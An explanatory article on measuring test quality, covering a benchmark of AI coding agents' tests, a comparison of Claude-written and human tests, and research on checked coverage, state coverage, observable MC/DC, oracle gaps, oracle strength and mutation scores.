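The benchmark runs the agent's tests on the working program, where they must pass. It then replaces the relevant code with a stub that does nothing and runs the tests again, and they must fail or crash. Another language model checks that the agent has described its tests accurately and that the tests cover every case on a list written by experts. The agent completes the task only if it passes all these checks.

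The table shows the share of tasks that some of the agents completed, averaged over three attempts. Each company's own coding tool gives its models extra features, while the minimal tool gives them only a command line.

| Model | Company's own tool | Minimal tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.5% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.8% | – |
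| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| GLM 5 | – | 28.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | – | 18.6% |

Every model passed the check with the stub more often than the check against the experts' list, usually by 10 to 15 percentage points, so many failures came from cases that the agent had not tested. A score of 44% therefore doesn't mean that the other 56% of the tests failed to notice the missing code. With only 90 tasks, differences of a few points between models are weak evidence that one is better.

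When Raghavendra and colleagues examined the tests that missed the stub, they found a recurring pattern. The tests covered a lot of behaviour but had weak assertions, so they passed on the broken code too. In one task, the agent had to test a function in the document manager paperless-ngx that processes messages in a mailbox. GPT-5.4 tested what happens when the user has already read all the messages:

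```python
def test_already_seen_messages():
    result = handle_mail_rule(rule)
    assert result == 0
    assert call_count == 0
    assert len(messages) == 2
```

The stub contained only `return 0`. It returned 0, made no calls and left both messages in the mailbox, so all three assertions passed.

These assertions check exact values, but the correct result in this situation is that nothing happens. The reference solution uses situations in which the function has something to do, such as marking two unread messages as read or deleting two of three messages. So although Raghavendra and colleagues describe the general problem as weak assertions, this test mainly needed a different input.

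They also report that agents mostly test what a function should do, and rarely test what it should not do or what should stay the same. The paperless-ngx example suggests that a test checking that nothing changes is useful only alongside a test in which something does change.

### Why another study found better results

The AI-written tests that Leith found to be about as good as human-written ones came mainly from Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote over several weeks under Leith's direction, along with 1,423 tests. Leith compared samples of these tests with samples from Django and Pandas in several ways:

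| Measure | Extractor | Django | Pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when someone undoes the code change they came with | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutants killed in the lines that this change affected | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutants killed in all relevant code that the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Tests with a critical or moderate weakness in their assertions | 14% | 11% | 9% |

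The first measure is lenient when a change adds a new function. Undoing the change removes the function, so any test that calls it fails, even one with no assertions. When a test still passed with the change undone, the main reason in all three projects was an assertion too loose to distinguish the old behaviour from the new.

The last two rows come from AI agents that read the tests, and a person verified the critical flaws. Extractor did somewhat worse on these measures than the human-written projects, but only six of its tests had critical flaws, so one or two different judgements would change that rate noticeably. The agents also found bad patterns, such as swallowed exceptions, in 24 of Extractor's 298 tests (8%), compared with 2% in Django and less than 1% in Pandas.

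One of the flawed tests concerns a function that looks for an image by its exact path and, if that fails, by part of its name. The test is supposed to check that an exact match takes priority, but it includes only one image. When Leith disabled the exact search, the test still passed because the other search found the same image. Adding a second image with a longer path that contains the first image's path would make the test effective.

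Leith suggests that earlier studies of AI-written tests were more pessimistic because they mostly used older models. This can't explain the contrast with SWE Atlas, where Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that wrote Extractor, completed only 32% of the tasks. The two studies measured different things. Leith asked whether the tests Claude wrote were as good as those that people write, so most of the results don't reflect tests that Claude should have written but didn't. In SWE Atlas, a task fails if the tests miss even one case on the experts' list.

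SWE Atlas also has no comparison with ordinary human-written tests, because the experts' own solutions had to pass every check. Both findings can therefore be true. In Leith's study, a typical test missed about half the mutants in the relevant code, whether a person or Claude wrote the test.

The agents also worked under different conditions. In SWE Atlas, an agent has to write tests for unfamiliar code that other people wrote. In Extractor, Claude wrote the program and its tests together, and 37% of the times it wrote or changed tests came after a bug fix. In those cases, the failure that the new test had to catch was already known.

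Leith's results apply to Python and to recent Claude models. In Quay, an open-source project with tests by several generations of Claude, 10.3% of the sampled tests by Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical flaws, compared with 3.7% of those by later models. Leith left the older tests out of the main comparison because their quality seemed much lower.

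## Can coverage be made to count only code that is checked?

Several measures count code as covered only if it runs and affects something that a test checks. Hossain and Dwyer call this approach *oracle-based coverage*. It exposes code whose results never reach an assertion, but a class can score 100% on some of these measures even if one of its methods is pseudo-tested.

### State coverage

In 2007, Ken Koster and David Kao proposed *state coverage*, which measures how much of what a program leaves behind its tests check. They call a statement *output-defining* if it sets a variable and nothing overwrites that value before the program returns control to the test. The measure is

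state coverage = output-defining statements that affect a checked value ÷ all output-defining statements.

The strict version requires each test to check every value it causes the program to leave behind, while the lenient version requires only that each output-defining statement be checked by at least one test in the suite.

Vanoverberghe and colleagues changed the definition in 2012. They count *state updates*, which are places in the code that write to a field of an object:

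state coverage = state updates that an assertion reads ÷ all state updates that the tests execute.

The tool records which place in the code last wrote to each field. When an assertion reads a field, the tool marks the code that last wrote to it as checked. A finer version also distinguishes between objects, so writes to the same field of two objects count as two updates.

The two definitions give different results for the `Calculation` class, whose test adds 6 and asserts that the total is even. The first gives 100%, because the assertion depends on every statement that sets the total. The second gives 50%, because `add` overwrites the initial 0 before the assertion reads the total. Both definitions count the update in `add` as checked, even though the test still passes when that update is removed.

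There is little evidence that test suites with higher scores find more faults. When Koster and Kao randomly removed assertions from the Commons Lang tests, the number of remaining assertions correlated much better with the mutation score than with state coverage. According to Hossain and Dwyer, tracing dependences more precisely might have given better results.

Vanoverberghe and colleagues used state coverage to find fields that no assertion read, then added assertions for them. They found five bugs with 33 new assertions in one library and none with 22 in another. In 2013, they asked people to write tests for programs with deliberate faults and found no significant correlation between the tests' state coverage and the number of faults detected.

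One possible reason is that a new test can lower the score even if it finds a bug. The test may execute updates that no earlier test reached. If its assertions don't read all of them, the number of executed updates can grow proportionally faster than the number checked.

### Checked coverage, step by step

Schuler and Zeller (2011), in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, introduced a measure that also counts the statements that help to compute a checked value. Their 2013 paper describes how the tool calculates it:

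1. Find the checks. The tool treats every call to one of JUnit's assertion methods as a check.
2. Run the tests and record every time the program reads or writes a variable or jumps to another part of the code.
3. Start at an assertion and work backwards through the record. For each value the assertion used, find the statement that last wrote it. This is a *data dependence*. Also find any condition that decided whether that statement would run, which is a *control dependence*. Repeat this for each statement found until there are no new ones.
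4. Combine the results for all assertions, and divide the number of statements found by the number that could have appeared.

The set of statements found in step 3 is a *dynamic backward slice*. It is dynamic because it includes only dependences that arose in that run. A static slice includes those that could arise in any run, so it tends to be larger.

The total in step 4 includes statements that the tests never executed. A low score can therefore mean that the tests don't run the code or that they don't check its results. To tell these cases apart, Schuler and Zeller suggest looking at the statements that ordinary coverage counts but checked coverage does not.

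The list class of Vera-Pérez and colleagues, which keeps a private version number, shows how this works. In Python, without the code that sets up an empty list, it looks like this:

```python
class VList:
    def add(self, item):
        self._elements.append(item)
        self._increment_version()

    def _increment_version(self):
        self._version += 1

    def size(self):
        return len(self._elements)

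def test_add():
    l = VList()
    l.add(1)
    assert l.size() == 1
```

The test executes all four statements in these methods, so statement coverage is 100%. Working backwards from the assertion gives a different result:

| Statement | In the slice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `return len(self._elements)` | Yes | It produces the number that the assertion compares |
| `self._elements.append(item)` | Yes | It changes the length of the list |
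| `self._increment_version()` | No | Nothing in the slice depends on this call |
| `self._version += 1` | No | Nothing in the slice reads the version number |

Checked coverage is therefore 50%, and the two unchecked statements handle the version number. In this case, slicing finds the same gap as extreme mutation without changing the program.

### A dependence is not a check

Slicing does not reveal that `add` in the `Calculation` class is pseudo-tested. The assertion uses the result of `is_even`, which reads the total, and the total depends on both `add` and the initial 0. Every statement is therefore in the slice, and checked coverage is 100%.

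In general, an assertion can detect a fault only if the faulty code can affect the value the assertion checks. Even then, the fault may leave that value unchanged, or the assertion may accept a wrong value. The test for the method that wraps text in an XML tag has the second problem because it checks only the closing tag. Maton and colleagues found that the slice still contains every statement the test executes.

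A very weak assertion can raise checked coverage a lot. In Jaxen, checked coverage of the parser is 0%, because the test that runs it ignores the results. Schuler and Zeller report that adding an assertion that the result is not null raises this to 65%. The test would still accept almost any wrong result.

Asserting that an object equals itself would also raise the score without checking anything useful. Schuler and Zeller therefore recommend the measure to developers who want to improve their own tests, but not to managers who want to evaluate them. Mutation testing accounts for the strength of an assertion, but people can manipulate that score too. In one study of programming courses, some students added meaningless code because its mutants were easy to kill.

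### What happens when assertions disappear

Schuler and Zeller compared three measures on seven open-source Java projects:

| Project | Statement coverage | Checked coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AspectJ (one module) | 36% | 14% | 28% |
| Barbecue | 39% | 22% | 6% |
| Commons Lang | 99% | 73% | 80% |
| Jaxen | 97% | 63% | 48% |
| Joda-Time | 81% | 50% | 54% |
| JTopas | 77% | 57% | 61% |
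| XStream | 94% | 28% | 72% |

Checked coverage is 17 to 66 percentage points below statement coverage. The difference is largest in XStream because a central part of it writes directly to memory, where the tool can't follow the data. In the other six projects, the average difference is 25 points.

The researchers then removed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the assertions from each test suite. For each of the first three levels, they averaged the results over 100 random selections. All three measures fell as more assertions were removed. Statement coverage fell least, because it lost only code that the removed assertions called. With 75% of the assertions gone, checked coverage was 36% below its original value and the mutation score was 29% below its own.

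Checked coverage falls by much less than the share of assertions removed, because a statement still counts as checked as long as one remaining assertion depends on it.

With all assertions removed, checked coverage was 0% in every project, because its slices start from assertions. But the tests still killed 54% of the mutants they had killed with the assertions in place, mostly because the program crashed.

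Schuler and Zeller conclude that checked coverage is more sensitive to missing assertions than mutation testing. This is true on average, but in four of the seven projects the two measures fell at about the same rate until all the assertions were gone. A more sensitive measure also isn't necessarily a better guide to how many faults the tests can catch. Checked coverage doesn't account for crashes, which reveal some faults even without assertions.

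### The gap between executed and checked code

In *Measuring and Mitigating Gaps in Structural Testing*, Hossain, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) defined the *coverage gap* as the share of code that tests execute but no assertion depends on. They calculated it by subtracting checked coverage from coverage, after adjusting the definition so that both use the same total. They did this for statements and for branches in the compiled program.

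Their example is a triangle class with eight statements. It stores three sides and a colour, and adds up the sides to get the perimeter. A bug sets the third side to the length of the second. The test creates a triangle with sides 2, 3 and 2, calls the method that returns the perimeter but ignores the result, and asserts only the colour. Coverage is 100%, but only two of the eight statements affect the colour, so checked coverage is 25% and the gap is 75 percentage points.

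Hossain and colleagues also built a tool that recommends what to assert. It looks for a method that reads the values computed by code that the tests run but don't check. In this example, that method returns the perimeter. An assertion that the perimeter is 7 would fail, because the faulty class returns 8.

In 13 Java applications with about 16,000 tests and 51,600 assertions, the gap ranged from 19 to 51 percentage points and averaged 35. To find out whether tests miss more faults when the gap is larger, the researchers created 180 test suites with gaps of different sizes and ran them on 96,000 mutants. They found a strong negative correlation between gap size and the share of mutants killed.

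Rahman and colleagues give the rank correlation as between −0.88 and −1.00, where −1 means that fault detection fell every time the gap grew. They repeated the experiment on 11 projects, switching off assertions and using their own measure of the gap, and got −1.00 in all of them. When they switched off every assertion in Commons CLI, the gap grew from 8.5 to 41.1 points and the share of faults detected fell from 90.6% to 48.6%.

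These correlations come from comparing stronger and weaker versions of the same test suite. They show that when a suite loses assertions, the gap grows and more faults go unnoticed. A project with a gap of 20 points does not necessarily have better tests than one with a gap of 40. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, fault detection fell by 0.62 to 1.57 points for each additional point of gap, depending on the project.

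The recommendations are more directly useful to a developer. Hossain and colleagues removed assertions and tested whether their tool would suggest the methods those assertions had checked. Its first five suggestions included 67% of these methods on average. Adding recommended assertions improved fault detection by 13 points on average and by up to 57.

### Requiring a condition to affect the output

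Checked coverage can count a statement even if a wrong value from it would disappear before reaching the assertion. *Observable MC/DC*, which Whalen and colleagues proposed in 2013, addresses this problem for true-or-false conditions.

It builds on *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which the aviation standard DO-178C requires for the most critical airborne software. For full MC/DC, tests must make each condition in a decision both true and false, and show that it can change the outcome of the decision on its own. But a later decision may hide that outcome. Consider an alarm that should sound if a machine is too hot or too fast, unless someone has disabled it:

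```python
needed = too_hot or too_fast
alarm = needed and enabled
```

Four tests are enough for full MC/DC:

| too_hot | too_fast | enabled | needed | alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | true | on |
| true | false | false | true | off |
| false | false | true | false | off |
| false | true | false | true | off |

If the programmer forgot `or too_fast`, only the last test would get a different value for `needed`, but the alarm is disabled in that test, so it would stay off either way. All four tests would pass, even if they check exactly whether the alarm is on. Checked coverage would not reveal the problem either, because the program reads `needed` to compute `alarm`, which puts the first line in the slice.

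Full observable MC/DC also requires each condition's effect to reach an output the oracle monitors. To check this, the tool tags each condition's value and follows the tag through the program. When another condition hides the effect, as the disabled alarm does here, the tag goes no further. The score is the share of tags that reach a monitored output. In this example, the tester has to add a test with `too_fast` and `enabled` both true and `too_hot` false, which would catch the fault.

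Ordinary MC/DC would also require this test if the program computed the alarm in one line, as `(too_hot or too_fast) and enabled`. The strength of ordinary MC/DC therefore depends on how programmers divide up their expressions, while observable MC/DC is less sensitive to this.

Whalen and colleagues tested observable MC/DC on four systems from Rockwell Collins, an avionics company. When the oracles checked only the outputs, test suites that satisfied observable MC/DC found a median of 17.5% more faults than those that satisfied ordinary MC/DC, and up to 88% more.

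In 2017, Meng and colleagues added the same requirement to branch coverage and other measures. Fault detection improved by an average of 126% with oracles that checked only outputs, but by 12% with oracles that checked every internal variable. This difference fits the requirement's purpose of helping errors reach an output, which is unnecessary when the oracle checks every variable.

The stricter requirement also makes tests longer and test suites larger, and it may be impossible to satisfy in full. It applies only to true-or-false conditions, so it would not reveal that the remainder operation in `is_even` hides a wrong total. It also does not guarantee that the oracle will detect a wrong output.

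### Crashes, exceptions and actions that don't happen

Slicing can also miss code that tests check. Tests often check for an exception by calling a method that should throw one and failing if it doesn't. When the method throws correctly, no assertion runs, so no slice includes the statements that lead to the exception.

Schuler and Zeller therefore tried treating every exception that a test catches as another starting point for a slice. This raised checked coverage by 2.5 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in Commons Lang and XStream. But it would also count code as checked when a test swallows exceptions, like the one in Commons Collections.

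Something similar happens when code works by preventing an action. Suppose a program throws an exception if a flag is false. In a normal run the flag is true and the program doesn't throw the exception, so no later value depends on the statement that set the flag. The slice leaves out that statement, even though a test would fail if the statement set the flag to false.

Whether crashes should count as checks depends partly on what the measure is for. Schuler and Zeller found that implicit checks accounted for 45% of the mutants killed by the original test suites. They argue that these checks should not count towards the quality of the oracle, because they are outside the programmer's control and catch only the most glaring faults. Rahman and colleagues count crashes, but report them separately, because they want to know whether tests would detect a change at all. Excluding crashes is more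 useful to a developer deciding where to add assertions, but an estimate of how many faults the tests would miss has to count crashes as detections.

### How often does slicing get it wrong?

Two recent studies compared slicing with direct changes to the program. Maton and colleagues (2025) built GapGrep, a tool that runs dynamic slicing, single-statement deletion and *observational slicing* on the same Java classes. Observational slicing keeps deleting lines as long as the behaviour of interest stays the same. Because the deletions accumulate, it can remove groups of lines that could not be deleted one at a time, and it can keep a line that could have been deleted on its own.

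The researchers applied GapGrep to 30 classes with 1,480 executed statements:

| Technique | Statements reported as unchecked | Median mutation score of these statements | Median time per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic slicing | 459 (31%) | 76% | 4.6 minutes |
| Observational slicing | 583 (39%) | 50% | 99 minutes |
| Deleting single statements | 67 (5%) | 32% | 20 seconds |

The tests killed most of the mutants in statements outside the dynamic slices, which suggests that many of those statements are protected. In one class from a Facebook library, none of the 26 executed statements was in a dynamic slice, yet deleting any one of them made a test fail.

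The 39% for observational slicing is less informative, because 345 of its 583 statements come from a single class of text utilities. Many of those 345 only load entries into a table of special characters. The three techniques also differ in which statements they report as unchecked. Of the statements reported by dynamic slicing or single deletion, only 6% were reported by both.

Rahman and colleagues compared slicing with Veritas, their tool for reversing decisions. Both tools could assess 8,419 branch outcomes in six Java projects:

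| | In a slice | Not in a slice |
|---|---|---|
| Veritas found a test that fails | 2,049 | 4,763 |
| Veritas found no such test | 482 | 1,125 |

19% of the outcomes that slicing counted as checked could be reversed without any test failing. Some of these reversals were harmless. In Commons Codec, one method checks whether its input is null and then calls another method that makes the same check, so skipping the first check doesn't change the result.

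The opposite error was far more common. Slicing missed 4,763 outcomes whose reversal made a test fail, including 734 detected only through a crash. In an estimated 3,064 cases, the decision was inside a method that the assertion called, such as the program's own method for comparing two objects. The slice starts before that method runs, so it leaves the method out.

One project, JFreeChart, accounts for most of both errors. In the other five, about 8% of the outcomes in a slice could be reversed without making a test fail, and slicing found just over half of the outcomes whose reversal did make a test fail. Slicing missed some outcomes because of faults in the slicing tool, not in the idea of checked coverage. Even so, a developer can't treat a high or low score as proof of whether code is checked.

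### Cost and available tools

Checked coverage appealed mainly because it needs only one run of the tests, while mutation testing needs many. But recording and analysing that run is slow. Joda-Time's tests took 37 seconds to run, but calculating their checked coverage took about two hours, compared with 46 minutes for mutation testing. For the AspectJ module, checked coverage took 43 minutes and mutation testing more than 20 hours. Schuler and Zeller's table of run times shows checked coverage was faster in five of the seven projects, though their text says four. They used a fast mutation tool that creates only a limited range of mutants.

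The software is also outdated. The original experiments and those of Hossain and colleagues used JavaSlicer, a 2008 tool that needs Java 6 or 7. Its 2021 successor, Slicer4J, can't read programs compiled for versions later than Java 9. When Rahman and colleagues tried Slicer4J on their 11 projects, it produced no result for three of them, and in some of the others many tests did not finish.

This may be one reason the approach has remained mostly a research topic. Hossain and Dwyer found only seven publications on oracle-based coverage from 2007 to 2023, and note that it has received little attention from researchers or practitioners.

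Newer tools avoid dynamic slicing. Veritas, which builds on PIT, worked on all 11 projects, but it needs a separate mutant for every branch outcome, so it loses the advantage of a single run. In return, it can report which tests executed a change and still passed. It also separates surviving mutants that need a new input from those that may need a better assertion. Of the 12,822 surviving mutants, 53% needed a new input because they never changed which branch the program took in any test.

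*State Field Coverage* proposes another measure of oracle quality, based on the fields that hold an object's state. It criticises earlier measures because some work only for particular kinds of oracle and others give developers too little guidance on what to improve.

For a developer working on a single Java class, the results of Maton and colleagues suggest that deleting statements is a better choice than slicing. Deletion was the fastest of the three techniques and produced the shortest list of unchecked statements, with the lowest mutation scores. But a short list can leave out real gaps, because tests that fail when a statement is deleted may still miss smaller faults in it.

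## How far does coverage overstate what a test suite would catch?

One way to estimate the overstatement is to subtract a suite's mutation score from its coverage. Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues (2023) call the difference the *oracle gap* in *Mind the Gap*. Unlike checked coverage, it accounts for how strong the assertions are.

### Coverage minus mutation score

For a file or a whole project, the formula is

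oracle gap = coverage − mutation score.

Tests can't kill a mutant in code they never run. Jain and colleagues therefore also define a *covered oracle gap*, which counts only the mutants in lines that the tests execute:

covered oracle gap = coverage − (killed mutants ÷ mutants in executed lines).

Suppose a file has 100 lines and a tool creates 50 mutants of it. The tests execute 80 of the lines, which contain 40 of the mutants. The tests kill 24 of those 40.

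| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80/100 | 80% |
| Mutation score | 24/50 | 48% |
| Oracle gap | 80 − 48 | 32 points |
| Mutation score in executed lines | 24/40 | 60% |
| Covered oracle gap | 80 − 60 | 20 points |

The two gaps differ by 12 points because ten mutants are in lines that no test runs. Stricter assertions on the existing tests couldn't kill those mutants.

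A large positive covered gap means that the tests run most of the file but miss many of its mutants, so a developer should look for missing or weak assertions before trying to raise coverage. Jain and colleagues recommend starting with files with unusually large gaps, since developers probably considered that code important enough to cover. The gap doesn't measure how many assertions are missing, because one assertion can kill many mutants. Du and colleagues could kill every surviving mutant that was detectable with the existing test data using 1.1% of the candidate assertions their tool identified. Some mutants also survive because a test lacks the right input, and the gap counts these together with the rest.

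The gap can also be negative. Suppose another file has 100 lines and 50 mutants. Its tests execute only 50 lines, but those lines contain 40 of the mutants, and the tests kill 36. Coverage is 50% and the mutation score is 72%, so the oracle gap is −22 points. The tests kill 90% of the mutants in the lines they execute, so the covered gap is 50 − 90 = −40 points. This can happen when the tests check a complicated calculation, which has many possible mutants, and skip logging or setup code, which has few. The developer would gain more from testing the remaining code, if it matters, than from adding assertions.

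Tests can have a covered gap of zero and still miss many of the mutants in the code they run. For example, the gap is zero if they execute half of a file and kill half of the mutants in that half. The formula also subtracts a percentage of mutants from a percentage of lines. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only the sign and approximate size of the gap are of interest.

### What coverage predicts in real files

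Jain and colleagues compared coverage with mutation scores in 45 popular Java projects, using up to 100 files per project and up to 100 mutants per file. Coverage accounted for 57% of the variation in mutation scores between files. When they counted only mutants in executed lines, it accounted for about 2%, so a file's coverage was almost no help in predicting how well the tests checked the lines they ran. Most of the link between coverage and mutation score therefore seems to exist because tests can't kill mutants in code they don't run.

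They also read the tests for all 26 files with more than 80% coverage and a mutation score below 20%. In 12 files, the tests clearly lacked several assertions and missed obvious defects. In another seven, the tests lacked one kind of assertion. The other seven were false alarms, where the surviving mutants changed things like log messages.

### Removing assertions and adding them back

Jain and colleagues tested whether the covered gap would guide developers correctly by weakening the tests for 25 well-tested files from five of the projects. They kept none, half or all of the unit tests, and none, half or all of the assertions in them. They left integration tests, system tests and unit tests that check for exceptions in place, because removing their assertions automatically would have been difficult or would have made the tests fail.

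For one file, `ShardingService.java`, the results were:

| Unit tests kept | Assertions kept | Covered oracle gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21.1 points |
| All | None | 40.6 points |
| All | Half | 31.8 points |
| All | All | 29.0 points |

On average across the 25 files, the gap grew fastest when the researchers added tests without assertions and shrank whenever they added assertions back. Assertions sometimes call methods that no other test code runs, and in rare cases this widened the gap in a file by raising coverage more than the mutation score.

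The average result follows almost directly from the formula, because tests can kill more mutants when an assertion is restored, while coverage usually stays about the same. The result confirms that the measure responds to missing assertions, but it doesn't show that files with large gaps contain more bugs.

A new test can raise both coverage and mutation score while widening the gap between them. In lmdbjava, a Java database library, a developer wrote a test for a method that the suite had not covered. Coverage of the file rose from 88.6% to 99.6% and its mutation score from 41.1% to 47.9%. But the covered gap grew from 47.5 to 51.6 points, because the new test ran the method only with valid inputs and never triggered its error checks.

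Extreme mutation would have missed many of these weaknesses. Descartes gave 14 of the 25 well-tested files a perfect score, yet in those files the tests killed as few as 61% of the ordinary mutants in executed lines. Jain and colleagues see the two methods as complementary, with extreme mutation most useful early in testing.

### Four cryptocurrencies, one task

Gaps are hard to compare across projects that do different things, so Jain and colleagues chose code with the same purpose, the validation of transactions and blocks in four cryptocurrencies. A fault there could be very expensive, so you would expect thorough tests.

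| File | Coverage | Mutation score | Mutation score in executed lines | Oracle gap | Covered oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, `tx_verify.cpp` | 98.7% | 75.8% | 83.1% | 22.9 | 15.5 |
| Ethereum, `block_validator.go` | 81.0% | 66.7% | 78.0% | 14.3 | 3.0 |
| Ethereum, `validation.go` | 60.0% | 42.2% | 76.4% | 17.8 | −16.4 |
| Avalanche, `add_subnet_validator_tx.go` | 79.1% | 44.3% | 67.1% | 34.8 | 12.0 |
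| Algorand, `eval.go` | 90.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | −9.7 | −9.7 |

(The paper's text says that all the raw gaps are positive, but its table gives −9.7 for Algorand.)

Bitcoin's tests have higher coverage than Algorand's but a much lower mutation score. They run almost every line but check less of what the code does, while Algorand's tests skip some unusual conditions and check nearly everything else.

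The tests for Ethereum's `validation.go` and the Avalanche file have almost the same mutation score, but they need different improvements. The Ethereum tests check the code they run fairly well but leave 40% of the file unexecuted, while the Avalanche tests run more of their file but check it less well. With only one or two files per project, these figures don't show which cryptocurrency has the best tests overall.

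Bitcoin's developers also use *fuzzing*, in which a tool runs the program on many automatically generated inputs. The fuzz tests cover about as much of `tx_verify.cpp` as the ordinary tests, but they killed just under 12% of the mutants, a gap of more than 80 percentage points between coverage and mutants killed. Developers don't know the inputs in advance, so they can't write down the expected results, and fuzzing relies mostly on crashes and on assertions inside the program to reveal bugs.

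Tests with a very large gap between what they run and what they check can still be worth running. The fuzz tests killed two mutants that no ordinary test did, and fuzzing has found subtle bugs in Bitcoin that hand-written tests would almost never catch.

### Changing only what the test should check

An ordinary mutant can survive because the input didn't trigger an error, because the error disappeared before it affected the result, or because no assertion checked the result. A test can also kill a mutant just by crashing. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, avoid much of this ambiguity with a measure called *oracle strength*. They change only the value a function returns or the type of exception it throws. The result is then wrong whenever the test reaches the changed statement, and the mutant's survival depends on whether the test checks that result.

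They call each returned value or exception that a test should check an *obligation*. Their tool changes it according to fixed rules. For example, it reverses true and false, adds 1 to a whole number, adds extra characters to a text, or replaces an empty list with a list of one item. The score is

oracle strength = obligations whose change makes an assertion fail ÷ obligations that the test reaches and the tool can change.

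In the correct `scale` function, the tool would change `return y // 10` to `return y // 10 + 1`, so the function would return 2 instead of 1 for an input of 10. A test that asserts only that the result is below 3 would still pass and get no credit, while one that compares the result with 1 would fail and get full credit.

If the changed value makes the test crash instead, Shi and colleagues call this an *incidental kill* and don't count it as a successful check. But if a test expects one type of exception and a replacement of another type escapes from the test, this does count, because the test accepted the original type and not the replacement.

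Some tests contain a check but suppress its failure. In Python, such a test might look like this:

```python
def test_negative_input():
    try:
        square_root(-1)
        assert False    # an exception should have come first
    except Exception:
        pass
```

If `square_root` wrongly returns a number, `assert False` fails, but the `except` block catches that failure and the test passes. Shi and colleagues keep such tests in the study, but exclude these *swallowed checks* from the assertion analysis and count them separately.

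The researchers applied the measure to tests that four language models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. Each model used four strategies, such as planning the tests first or revising them after seeing which mutants survived. Of the 14,320 test files, 10,329 ran successfully and contained real tests. They excluded 1,073 files in which one of the strategies had produced only a placeholder test asserting that true is true.

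| What the test should check | Oracle strength |
|---|---|
| True-or-false values | 0.899 |
| Enum constants and class references | 0.868 |
| Text | 0.862 |
| Objects | 0.800 |
| Numbers | 0.781 |
| Collections, such as lists | 0.710 |
| All returned values | 0.842 |
| Exceptions | 0.625 |

The score for objects combines two very different results. The tests usually detected the change when the tool replaced an object with null, but they detected only 53 of 163 changes, a score of 0.325, when it kept the object and filled it with default values. Many tests apparently confirm that a function returns an object without checking its contents. For exceptions, a common weakness is an assertion that accepts any type of exception.

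Scores differ between types partly because the rules change some values more than others. Reversing true and false is the largest change possible, while adding 1 to a number is a small change that a loose assertion can miss. Each score also measures only whether the tests detected one particular change, not whether they checked the whole result.

Oracle strength also excludes code the tests never reach, so a test file can score well by checking a few easy cases carefully. Shi and colleagues emptied the blocks that handle exceptions for a separate measure that does penalise unreached code, and the score was only 0.100. The overall score of 0.842 for returned values therefore does not estimate how many faults these tests would catch.

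### What a mutation score can stand for

A mutation score depends on what the researchers count. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports a score of 26% if the total includes mutants in code that no test runs, and 41% for the same tests if it doesn't. Both scores count timeouts as kills. Mutation scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same counting rules and similar mutants.

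Equivalent mutants lower the score, and no program can identify them all, because deciding whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable. In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) spent more than 160 hours examining 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects by hand. They estimate that 1.8% to 5.2% of all mutants were equivalent, depending on the project, with a median of about 3%. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, a 2026 paper, cites earlier estimates of 4% to 39%. Part of the difference may come from older tools, some of which made kinds of changes that often had no effect.

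At the rates Kushigian and colleagues found, equivalent mutants would add only about two to five percentage points to an oracle gap. They are a bigger nuisance for a developer reviewing the mutants that survive. If 5% of mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80% of all mutants, a quarter of the survivors are equivalent, so no test can kill them.

Crashes affect the score in the other direction. *To Kill a Mutant* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2023) found that crashes contribute substantially to the test failures that kill mutants. Such kills may also be less informative than kills by assertions. In *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (2023), models located real faults most accurately when they learned only from mutants killed by assertions, excluding those killed by exceptions or timeouts.

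Mutants also differ from the mistakes programmers make. Jain and colleagues report that a 2014 study by Just and colleagues found that 73% of real faults correspond to common kinds of mutation, which leaves about a quarter that don't. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may include too many simple arithmetic and logical errors and too few faults in algorithms or data structures. Still, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites research from 2014, 2021 and 2022, including work at Google, that linked detecting mutants to detecting real faults. A higher mutation score can therefore be evidence of better tests, but a score of 80% doesn't mean a suite would catch 80% of future bugs.

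*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found that when language models wrote tests for bug-free code, models whose suites averaged higher branch coverage or mutation scores also tended to detect more real bugs. But both measures only weakly predicted differences in bug detection between suites from the same model. When the code already contained the bug, coverage didn't indicate whether the tests would find it, and mutation analysis couldn't be used because it requires tests that pass on the original program.

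## Do more assertions make a better test suite?

When researchers sampled tests from one project's suite, the samples with more assertions killed more mutants. But across test suites that language models wrote for different Python classes, suites with more assertions killed a slightly smaller share of mutants. The results differ mostly because the second comparison was between suites for different classes rather than samples from the same suite.

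### Assertions in tests and in programs

An assertion in a test usually checks a result for inputs specified in the test. Developers also put assertions inside the program, where they check its state whenever that code runs, whether in a test or in normal use. In the `Calculation` class, `add` could assert that its argument is a whole number. If such an assertion fails during a test, the test normally fails too, even if it has no assertions of its own.

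*Assertion density* usually means the number of assertions per thousand lines of code. *How the Experience of Development Teams Relates* applies the term to test classes, while other studies apply it to the program, so a finding about one kind of density doesn't automatically hold for the other.

### Samples from one test suite

Zhang and Mesbah (2015), in *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java projects with 5,892 tests and 24,701 assertions. They built 6,700 smaller test suites from these.

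The researchers first picked random sets of tests of different sizes. The number of assertions in a set had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.97 with its mutation score, but so did the number of tests, because larger sets had more of both. To separate the two effects, they then kept every test and removed only assertions, at random.

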